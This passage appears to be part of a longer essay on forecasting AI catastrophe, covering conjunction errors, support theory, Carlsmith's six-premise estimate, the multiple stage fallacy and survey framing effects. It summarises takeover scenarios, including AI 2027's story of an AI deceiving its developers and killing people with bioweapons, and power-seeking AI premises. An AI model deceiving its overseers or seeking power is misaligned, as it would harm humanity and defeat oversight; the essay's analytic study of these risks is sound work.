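Hertwig had predicted that the wordings "and are" and "who are" would remove the error, and they did when students judged nothing else. When students also judged other groups, the error returned with every clearer wording tested. Kahneman thought that judging other groups too encouraged students to rely on overall resemblance. The results were less consistent for a second character, an artistic dropout called James, and Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about how to interpret the findings.

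Frequency wording is therefore a partial remedy, and the ambiguity of "and" explains only some of the error. The remedy works best when people see the general claim beside the specific one, but readers of a story about an AI takeover normally see only the story. An interviewer who wants their estimate should also ask how probable a takeover is by any route. Someone who gives the story 10% and a takeover by any route 5% can then notice the contradiction.

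### AI 2027 as a forecast and as an illustration

The best-known detailed story of an AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. China steals one of the company's models, the race between the two countries speeds up, and OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them. In one of the story's two endings, the company carries on and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

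Each uncertain detail makes a story less likely to be right as a whole, but a reader can easily think the story is likely because each event makes the next seem natural. Suppose a story contains 20 uncertain details, and each has a 90% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were. The chance that the whole story is right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each detail has an 80% chance, it is about 1%. Even excellent forecasters who write a story this detailed should expect to get something wrong.

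The usual defence is that such a story illustrates one of many routes to the same outcome. This is a good defence, because the probability of a catastrophe is the total over all the routes. If 100 separate routes each had a 0.1% chance of being the one that happened, the total would be 10%. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

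The defence also shows which criticisms of *AI 2027* matter most. Showing that China would fail to steal the model would expose a fault in the story but barely weaken the wider argument, since the AI could deceive its makers without the theft. Showing that 2027 is too early would also do little to weaken it, unless the delay gives people time to make AI safe. But showing that AI systems are unlikely to develop harmful aims and hide them would weaken most stories of this kind.

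People who use the defence still have to say something about the other routes. One plausible story does not show that there are many, and several stories may all depend on the same doubtful step.

Detailed reassurances have the same problem. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who dismisses the risk of a nanotechnology war because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, then stop it spreading until there is a defence against every attack. Someone might also say that AI developers will test each system thoroughly, notice any dangerous behaviour, delay the release, fix the cause and prevent the model from being stolen. If safety depends on all five steps, and each has a 90% chance of working given the ones before, the chance that they all work is only 59%.

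### Listed and unlisted routes

A detailed story can draw attention away from everything it leaves out. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each will all happen only 48% of the time, while at least one of seven independent events with a 10% chance each will happen 52% of the time. Human extinction could happen in several ways, including some that nobody has thought of, so by this argument people would underestimate its probability. But a list of possible causes makes "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy", as Yudkowsky puts it, so forecasters are tempted to tell a single story.

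Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this kind of error in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. Describing an event in more detail, or unpacking it into the ways it could happen, tends to increase its support. It reminds people of possibilities they had missed and makes the ones they already had in mind more prominent.

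Listing specific scenarios could change the judged probability of an AI catastrophe without any new evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 1/10, or 10%. If someone unpacks the catastrophe into a takeover, a terrorist attack and an accident, with support of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, its total support rises to 2 and its probability to 2/11, or about 18%. If they instead list ways for things to go well, and the support for "it does not" rises from 9 to 14, the probability of catastrophe falls to 1/15, or about 7%.

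In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave an average of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

Yudkowsky describes an experiment with real travel plans that had a more extreme result. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked business students who were about to visit Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. The students offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip. Insurance for the whole trip includes the flight home, so it can't be worth less, but "the whole trip" brings no particular attack to mind.

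A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used one to test how people judge possibilities that a list omits. They showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and all other problems. People estimated how often each branch caused the failure, and gave the last one an average of 7.8%.

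Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to these causes, so the second group should have moved that 39% to "all other problems", for a total of about 47%. Instead, they gave "all other problems" an average of only 14% and spread most of the missing probability over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake, although they must have known that ignition systems can fail.

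A reader who sees a report on three ways AI could cause a catastrophe will probably assign too much of the total risk to those three and too little to "something else". A reader who sees a list of safeguards may similarly neglect unlisted ways of getting round them. Fischhoff and his colleagues compared the groups' estimates with each other and not with repair records, so they could not tell which group was most accurate. Listing possibilities separately can correct an estimate that was too low because people had forgotten something, but it can also inflate one that was already right.

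### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to split an AI catastrophe into steps and give each one a probability. It covers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with harmful aims seek power and humanity permanently loses control. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows how many of 1,000 imagined worlds would still be heading for catastrophe after each step.

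| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 650 |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 520 |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 208 |
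| Some of the AI in use seeks power in this way and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 54 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%.

Carlsmith explains the two lowest probabilities. On the third premise, he expects it to be very hard to build an AI system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and they might get one by training against the power-seeking they can see. On the fifth, he thinks a trillion dollars of damage is very far from the loss of control over the world, and the damage would give people strong reasons to act. But he also thinks a world that had let things get so far would already be in serious trouble.

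Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the product a lot. If every probability is ten percentage points higher, with the last one capped at 100%, the result is 12.7%. If every probability is ten points lower, it is 1.6%. Two people who differed by about 20 points on each premise could therefore, without either holding an extreme opinion, differ almost eightfold on the conclusion, about as much as the XPT's two groups did.

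A ten-point increase in a premise's probability raises the product more when the premise is less likely to begin with. Raising the third premise from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising the second from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

Carlsmith did not claim much precision. His result ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high ones. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever was on his mind. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were worried, which probably influenced him in ways he could not fully correct.

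In May 2022, about a year after releasing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had already been considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do far worse. To reach a total of 10% by changing that premise alone, he would have had to raise its probability from 40% to about 78%. Smaller increases in several premises would also have been enough.

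### The multiple stage fallacy

Some of Carlsmith's critics think his method was bound to produce a low number. In 2016 Yudkowsky used the term "multiple stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a small result. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

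One surprising result does not show that 2% was a bad forecast, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable at the time. He objects to the reasoning behind it. Someone who imagines Trump winning four stages should also imagine learning from those wins that he is a much stronger candidate than they thought, and so give him a better chance in the fifth.

Suppose you think making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, so each has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying the three 50% chances together gives a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. But if the three are independent once the difficulty is fixed, the correct figure is 36.5%, because a hard problem makes all three likely to go wrong together.

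The correct answer is nearly three times as high. All three go wrong 72.9% of the time if the problem is hard and 0.1% of the time if it is easy, so the overall probability is 36.5%. To get this answer in stages, you would have to use 50% for the first failure, 82% for the second and 89% for the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Many people are uneasy about giving such high probabilities to events in an imagined future, and choose something closer to 50%.

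In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objects that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about every stage, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of stages. For six stages that is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and for three it is 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between the two.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. He also acknowledged that his figure was a lower bound, since AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe without every premise being true. He thought this might make the figure a percentage point or two too low.

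Soares's own probabilities came to 77% with three premises and about 69% with six, so doubling the number of stages lowered his estimate by eight points. His estimate differed from Carlsmith's by more than 60 points in both versions. The number of stages can explain only a small part of that difference, unless it affected Carlsmith far more than Soares. They disagreed about the premises themselves. For example, Soares put the third premise at 90%, while Carlsmith put it at 40%.

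Soares also thinks that Carlsmith should have treated survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, because a less careful group of researchers could still solve an easy problem. He also thinks that some arguments do have many necessary steps, and that multiplying the probabilities is the right way to assess them. For example, it correctly gives a very low probability to the claim that you will win the lottery and then have lightning strike you while a shark is eating you.

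Multiplying is valid because the probability that several things all happen is always the product of their probabilities, provided each one takes the earlier ones into account. People go wrong when they choose the wrong numbers or treat an optional step as necessary. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman for using the method to estimate the chance that frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities did take the earlier steps into account, and that he wanted to see more examples of how useful the method was before anyone called it a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters had used the method all the time.

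A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superhuman AI, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods do so if training fails, 60% that people shut it down after a near miss, and 20% that it could not defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five protections fail is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He knew about the multiple stage fallacy and replied that "errors are possible in both directions", since people also forget to multiply.

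Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the five stages omit other routes to catastrophe. A person could use an obedient AI system to build a weapon, or people could gradually hand over control to stay competitive. The blogger had put misuse at 8%, three times his figure for the five stages, but had counted it separately. Harms also shows that splitting an event into stages can make it look far too likely. If a cautious forecaster gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year, because anything higher sounds overconfident, the implied chance of doom within a century is 63%.

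Arguments for doom can go wrong in the same way. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a sceptic, considers the claim that two dozen things will change once AI becomes too strong for humans to correct, and that engineers cannot get them all right the first time. If each has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all 24 do is 29%. To reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. But the same reasoning would imply that nobody could build a program that draws pictures, because it would have to learn hands, birds, colours and much else separately. Such programs exist because those problems are related, so learning to solve one helps with the others. The pessimist never explains why making AI safe is different.

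Forecasters can check whether working in stages changes their estimate by also estimating the conclusion directly. In 2023 a group of superforecasters did this with Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying their median answers to the six premises gives about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Some of that difference may be due to arithmetic, because the product of medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. If working in stages caused the whole difference, it lowered the estimate fivefold. The superforecasters' direct estimate was still only a fifth of Carlsmith's original one.

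## How the question changes the number

Asking superforecasters for six probabilities instead of one may have lowered their estimate of the catastrophe Carlsmith describes by a factor of five. The XPT's organisers found a far larger effect when they changed how they asked the public about extinction.

They first surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person eventually dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). These were the median answers:

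| Outcome by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | 1-in-X chance, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

At 2%, extinction from AI would be 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death from lightning, and at 1 in 30 million it would be a hundredth as likely. The two estimates are too far apart to both reflect a settled opinion, and perhaps few of the graduates had any number in mind before the survey.

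The relative size of the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave a 1-in-X chance. The graduates seem to have had a rough idea of how AI compares with other threats but very little idea of the absolute risk.

Other surveys that used percentages have given similar answers for extinction in general. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes a survey of 395 Americans whose median estimate for the next 100 years was also 5%. Answers about AI vary more. The median was about 15% in the earlier American survey that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, compared with the graduates' 2%. Even when surveys that use the same format agree, their agreement is no evidence that the format gives accurate answers.

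### Format or examples

The organisers changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, and either could explain the drop.

Asking for odds instead of a percentage may change the answer because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, and associate long odds with lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is extremely unlikely but not impossible might write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. A 1-in-1,000 chance sounds fairly high, but the same chance written as 0.1% sounds low.

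The examples may matter because of anchoring. A 1-in-50 chance of extinction looks enormous next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of death from lightning. But the examples can also teach people who have never thought about how small a risk can be. The lightning figure gives them a sense of scale, so their lower answer might be a better one. Anyone who remembered the first survey may also have taken the new list as a hint that their earlier answer was too high.

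To separate these effects, researchers could assign people at random to four groups and ask each person only once. The organisers' two surveys cover only two of the four combinations:

| Answer format | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Median of 2% | Not tested |
| 1-in-X chance | Not tested | Median of 1 in 30 million |

If people who saw the examples as percentages (50% for the coin, about 0.0003% for lightning) also gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible. If people gave tiny answers when they filled in X without examples, the format would be responsible. A fifth group could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100), to test whether the choice of examples matters. Readers who discussed the result proposed several of these variations and disagreed about whether the format or the examples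 had more effect.

This experiment would explain why the answers differ, but it would not show which are more accurate. For that, researchers would have to try both formats on rare events whose true frequency they know.

### Whether experts are affected

The tournament's experts and superforecasters did not take the follow-up survey. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not thought much about this kind of framing when designing the tournament. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

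A sceptic agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still be huge. Suppose the other format lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' answers ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The sceptic made up these factors, but they show that the format could change which group is more worried, as well as the size of the estimates.

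Some evidence supports the employee. About half of the superforecasters answered 0.38% or less, so they did not feel limited to whole percentages, and some participants went below one in a million. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that skilled forecasters gained the most accuracy from precise numbers when probabilities were very small, though his example was the difference between 5% and 2%. The tournaments in which superforecasters earned their reputation mostly used questions whose answers experts expected to fall between 10% and 90%, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone can judge a one-in-a-million risk.

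Participants may have had other anchors too. One reader noticed that the XPT's background material on AI listed earlier forecasts and surveys, including a figure of 5%. Someone with no firm opinion could easily have started from that figure.

A later test could settle how strong the effect is in experts. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for future research. But in October 2025 Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once, in the original survey of graduates.

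### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' answers also depend on the wording of the question, though the known effects on their risk estimates are much smaller. In the 2023 survey described by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, each respondent answered one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. All three asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment but differed in the cause or the deadline:

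| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Yet researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high. The 2022 survey found the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control may have given researchers a specific route to think about, much as unpacking an event does.

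In another, broader question, Grace and her colleagues told the respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. People who have to leave room for four other outcomes may be less inclined to give the worst one a very high number.

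Estimates can also differ this much between surveys that use the same outcomes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median estimate of 2% for the worst outcome in a 2019 survey of researchers, compared with 5% in 2016.

Wording has had a larger effect on forecasts of when AI will reach human level. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047 and in every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be close. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, with medians of 45 years for tasks and 120 years for occupations.

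Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although the question was only about when replacing them would be feasible.

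The researchers' dates also depended on whether they were asked for a probability or a number of years. Half gave the probability of reaching a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The estimated time until a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 34 years with fixed periods and 17 years with fixed probabilities.

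Framing still affects AI experts when they estimate AI risk. It changed their estimates only about twofold, but AI Impacts has not tried anything as drastic as switching from percentages to a 1-in-X chance with examples.

### The dispute over the researchers' 5%

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the survey in early 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. He particularly objected to questions that required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would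 happen.

The assumption Dietterich objected to does not explain the famous 5%, because none of the three extinction questions included it. The question that did include it produced the lowest mean. Specifying a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, might have raised the estimate, since the extinction question that mentioned loss of control had the highest median.

Grace replied to the critics that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts later added that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. This is a fair answer to the charge that the whole survey was about doom, but it does not address Dietterich's other complaint that most respondents had probably not done a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts itself calls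 the forecasts rough and unreliable.

A harder objection to answer is that some researchers may write "5%" for a chance they regard as tiny. Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%. She also doubts that the many answers of 10% or 50% were meant to express tiny probabilities. And if people lowered their estimates after thinking about other rare events, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower numbers, but in the survey their numbers were similar or somewhat higher.

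Her reply works well against the idea that people were rounding, but less well against anchoring, because someone choosing from a mental scale of 1 to 99 could pick 5% as a suitably low number without first thinking of 0.0001%. Also, the researchers who had thought most about the subject may have done so because they were already worried.

The objection casts more doubt on the median than on the mean. In the extreme case where every researcher who answered less than 10% really meant zero, the median would drop from 5% to zero. But at least 41% of respondents answered 10% or more to each version of the question, so at most 59% of answers would change, each by less than ten percentage points. The mean would fall by less than 5.9 points, from 16.2% to no lower than 10.3%. To bring it down to a fraction of a percent, one would have to argue that the researchers who answered 20% or 50% did not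 mean those figures either.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

The way people enter an estimate can also change it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range of probabilities. They then read an argument about AI risk and answered again.

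Before reading anything, people who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers than the others. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", while a single button covered 5% to 25%. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls with Grace, suggested that the extra buttons at the low end made low answers more noticeable and socially acceptable. Someone made a similar complaint about a multiple-choice question on existential catastrophe from AI, which offered fourteen answers below 10% but only two above 90%.

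People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. A researcher could easily mistake these shifts for changes of opinion.

Across all input methods in the main poll, 65% of answers stayed the same after people read an argument, 20% rose and 15% fell. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. As a control, some people read that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which is no reason to expect extinction. Their responses were similar to those of people who read the real arguments, so many of the changes may have been noise.

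An appeal to expert opinion, which mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, did worst of all the arguments at raising estimates. One reader suggested that people had anchored on the 5%. Since the median answer in the polls was 11%, this would have lowered most people's estimates. If so, the researchers' 5% might reassure the public instead of alarming it. This explanation is speculative and rests on an informal poll that AI Impacts did not analyse carefully, but researchers could easily test it by telling different people different numbers.

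### A predicted vote reported as a probability

A published number is sometimes the answer to a different question from the one readers assume. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to its first report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days.

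The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the progress so far. The 23% was therefore a forecast of a vote share, not the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, just as an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that people with very different beliefs can give the same answer. Here are two invented experts:

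| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 25% |
| Panellists who will say "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 80% |
| Panellists who will say "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 4% |
| Expected share of panellists | 23% | 23% |

Expert A's expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, or 23%, and Expert B's is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, also 23%. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so each expert's best answer is their expected share. If it used absolute error instead, each expert's best answer would be the share they expect in the more likely case, which is 15% for A and 4% for B.

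Hardly anyone in the middle of a long survey would work out what the question was asking. With descriptions of the three scenarios, it took up three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it, and titotal suspects that many others answered as if it had asked for the probability of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, first noticed the problem, and the institute had corrected its report by early December 2025. The institute now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but it cannot show which question each person thought they were answering.

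The institute had a good reason for asking about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the criticism did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts this and notes that the question was only one of 18, but recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the vote.

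Bouchard also thought that the "slow" scenario, the option with the least progress, already included too much, such as household robots that could load a dishwasher. Starting the list there might make fast progress seem normal, just as the extra buttons may have made low probabilities seem normal. Other people had told the institute that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Because people read the same text so differently, two panellists could choose the same scenario and expect quite different things.

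### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons between the public and other groups are the least reliable. When both groups gave percentages, the college graduates' estimate for AI was five times the superforecasters'. When the graduates answered in the form "1 in X", their estimate was less than a hundred-thousandth of the superforecasters' percentage. Until all the groups answer in both formats, nobody can tell whether the public is more or less worried than the specialists, so it is premature to use films or news coverage to explain where the public falls between them.

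The question format is less likely to explain the XPT's gap between AI experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered in the same format. It could account for the whole gap only if it had raised the experts' answers eight times as much as the superforecasters'. This is possible, as in the sceptic's example, but less likely because the experts held the firmest views on the subject and both groups had months to reconsider their numbers. The experts probably were more worried, although the true difference could be much smaller or larger than eightfold.

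The leaders in AI safety and existential risk who answered in 2026 still look more worried than the researchers of 2023. The leaders gave a median of 25%, while the researchers gave 10% even when the question mentioned loss of control. Few people who consider the risk negligible would answer 25%. Comparisons with the Harvard audience are less reliable because its question had different wording and answer options.

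Changes in forecasts over time are easier to trust if the question's wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. That change is small compared with the 69-year gap between their dates for tasks and occupations, but the date for occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years. The researchers had therefore come to expect faster progress, regardless of which date was closer to what they believed.

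## Expert and lay judgement in other fields

If expertise protected people from the errors described so far, AI specialists' estimates would deserve more weight than anyone else's. In some experiments, expertise did not stop doctors from committing the conjunction fallacy or research psychologists from expecting too much of small samples. But those experts were answering puzzles that psychologists had written, and they may do better in their ordinary work. Other fields allow a fairer test, because researchers can compare experts' judgements with what happened.

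### What people mean by "risk"

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who had worked together on the 1978 study of causes of death, ran the best-known comparison of experts and lay people. They listed 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Three lay groups and 15 experts rated the risk of dying from each across American society as a whole, giving the least risky item a 10 and scoring the others relative to it.

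*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports the correlation between each group's ratings and the number of deaths per year, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Group | Correlation with annual deaths |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 |
| Club of business and professional people | 0.56 |
| Students | 0.50 |

Slovic and his colleagues concluded that lay people judged risk differently from experts, not that they got the risks wrong. Most experts take "risk" to mean something like deaths per year, while lay ratings also reflected how much people dreaded a hazard, how unfamiliar it was and whether it could kill many people at once. The League members rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the experts put it twentieth. Yet the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an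 average year, since they were worried about the possibility of a disastrous year.

Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average. Someone who calls the second one riskier thinks one huge disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, which is not a mistake in arithmetic.

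Two people could agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, while one finds this terrifying and the other finds it acceptable. Dread would explain why they disagree about how serious the risk is, even though they agree about its probability. This defence of lay people is only partial, because the researchers asked about the risk of dying, and anyone who rated a hazard by how dreadful it seemed was answering a slightly different question.

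People can also mistake an expert's worry for a high probability. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a survey from October 2005, when many people feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu. Most public health experts gave around a 10% chance that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between humans within three years. Technology experts, who planned how to keep society running, gave higher figures. They had probably seen how concerned the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But a 10% chance was good reason for concern, because the health experts expected the disease to kill 15% of those infected.

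The pandemic did not occur, but a single outcome is weak evidence of which group's estimate was more accurate. Someone who hears an alarmed AI researcher could make the same inference and estimate a higher risk than the researcher does.

### The evidence that experts judge risks better

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately.

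The first conclusion is surprising because most of the nine studies reported large differences. Toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists generally saw less danger than lay people did. But Rowe and Wright pointed out that the groups also differed in sex, education and other characteristics that affect how people judge risk. A later Dutch study of the Y2K bug had the same problem. Of its computer experts, 93% were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of its lay participants.

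The evidence on accuracy was even thinner. Only Slovic and his colleagues had compared people's ratings with actual deaths, and their 15 experts are very unlikely to have been experts on all the hazards they rated, which included mountain climbing and spray cans. The review therefore leaves open whether experts are more accurate, because researchers had barely tested it.

*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared life insurance underwriters, who assess people's risk of death for a living, with university students. Both groups put the causes of death in roughly the right order but overestimated nearly all of the probabilities. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more deaths one cause produced than another, but both groups underestimated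 the differences between common and rare causes.

The underwriters' training may explain why they did so little better. Insurers judge trainees by how closely they agree with senior underwriters, not by how accurately they predict deaths. An underwriter who accepts a customer by mistake may not find out for 20 years, if ever.

Experience helped more in *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004), which compared 36 Turkish army helicopter pilots, who had flown 2,412 hours on average, with 28 trainees, who had flown 55. All were men who had attended the same military schools, which removes most of the differences that Rowe and Wright had complained about. They rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. On average, the pilots' ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents had happened, while the trainees' had a correlation of −0.04, or essentially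 none.

The trainees gave lightning strikes an average rating of 69 and the pilots gave them 49, although the accident record contained none. Thomson and colleagues suggest that training may have created an availability bias. Instructors spent about as much time on very rare causes of accidents as on common ones, so the rare ones came to mind just as easily. AI risk specialists, who spend their careers studying how AI could go wrong, might have the same bias, though nobody has tested this.

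A correlation of 0.29 is still low. The pilots gave higher ratings to incidents that were more likely to injure someone, so they too seem to have counted severity as part of "risk". Pilots with more flying hours also tended to make riskier choices in imagined emergencies, such as overloading a helicopter to rescue four more people. Experience may have made the pilots both better judges and overconfident.

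### Calibration by profession

A correlation shows whether people rank risks correctly, but not whether their probabilities are right. For that, researchers have to check calibration, and the results vary greatly between professions:

| Experts | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
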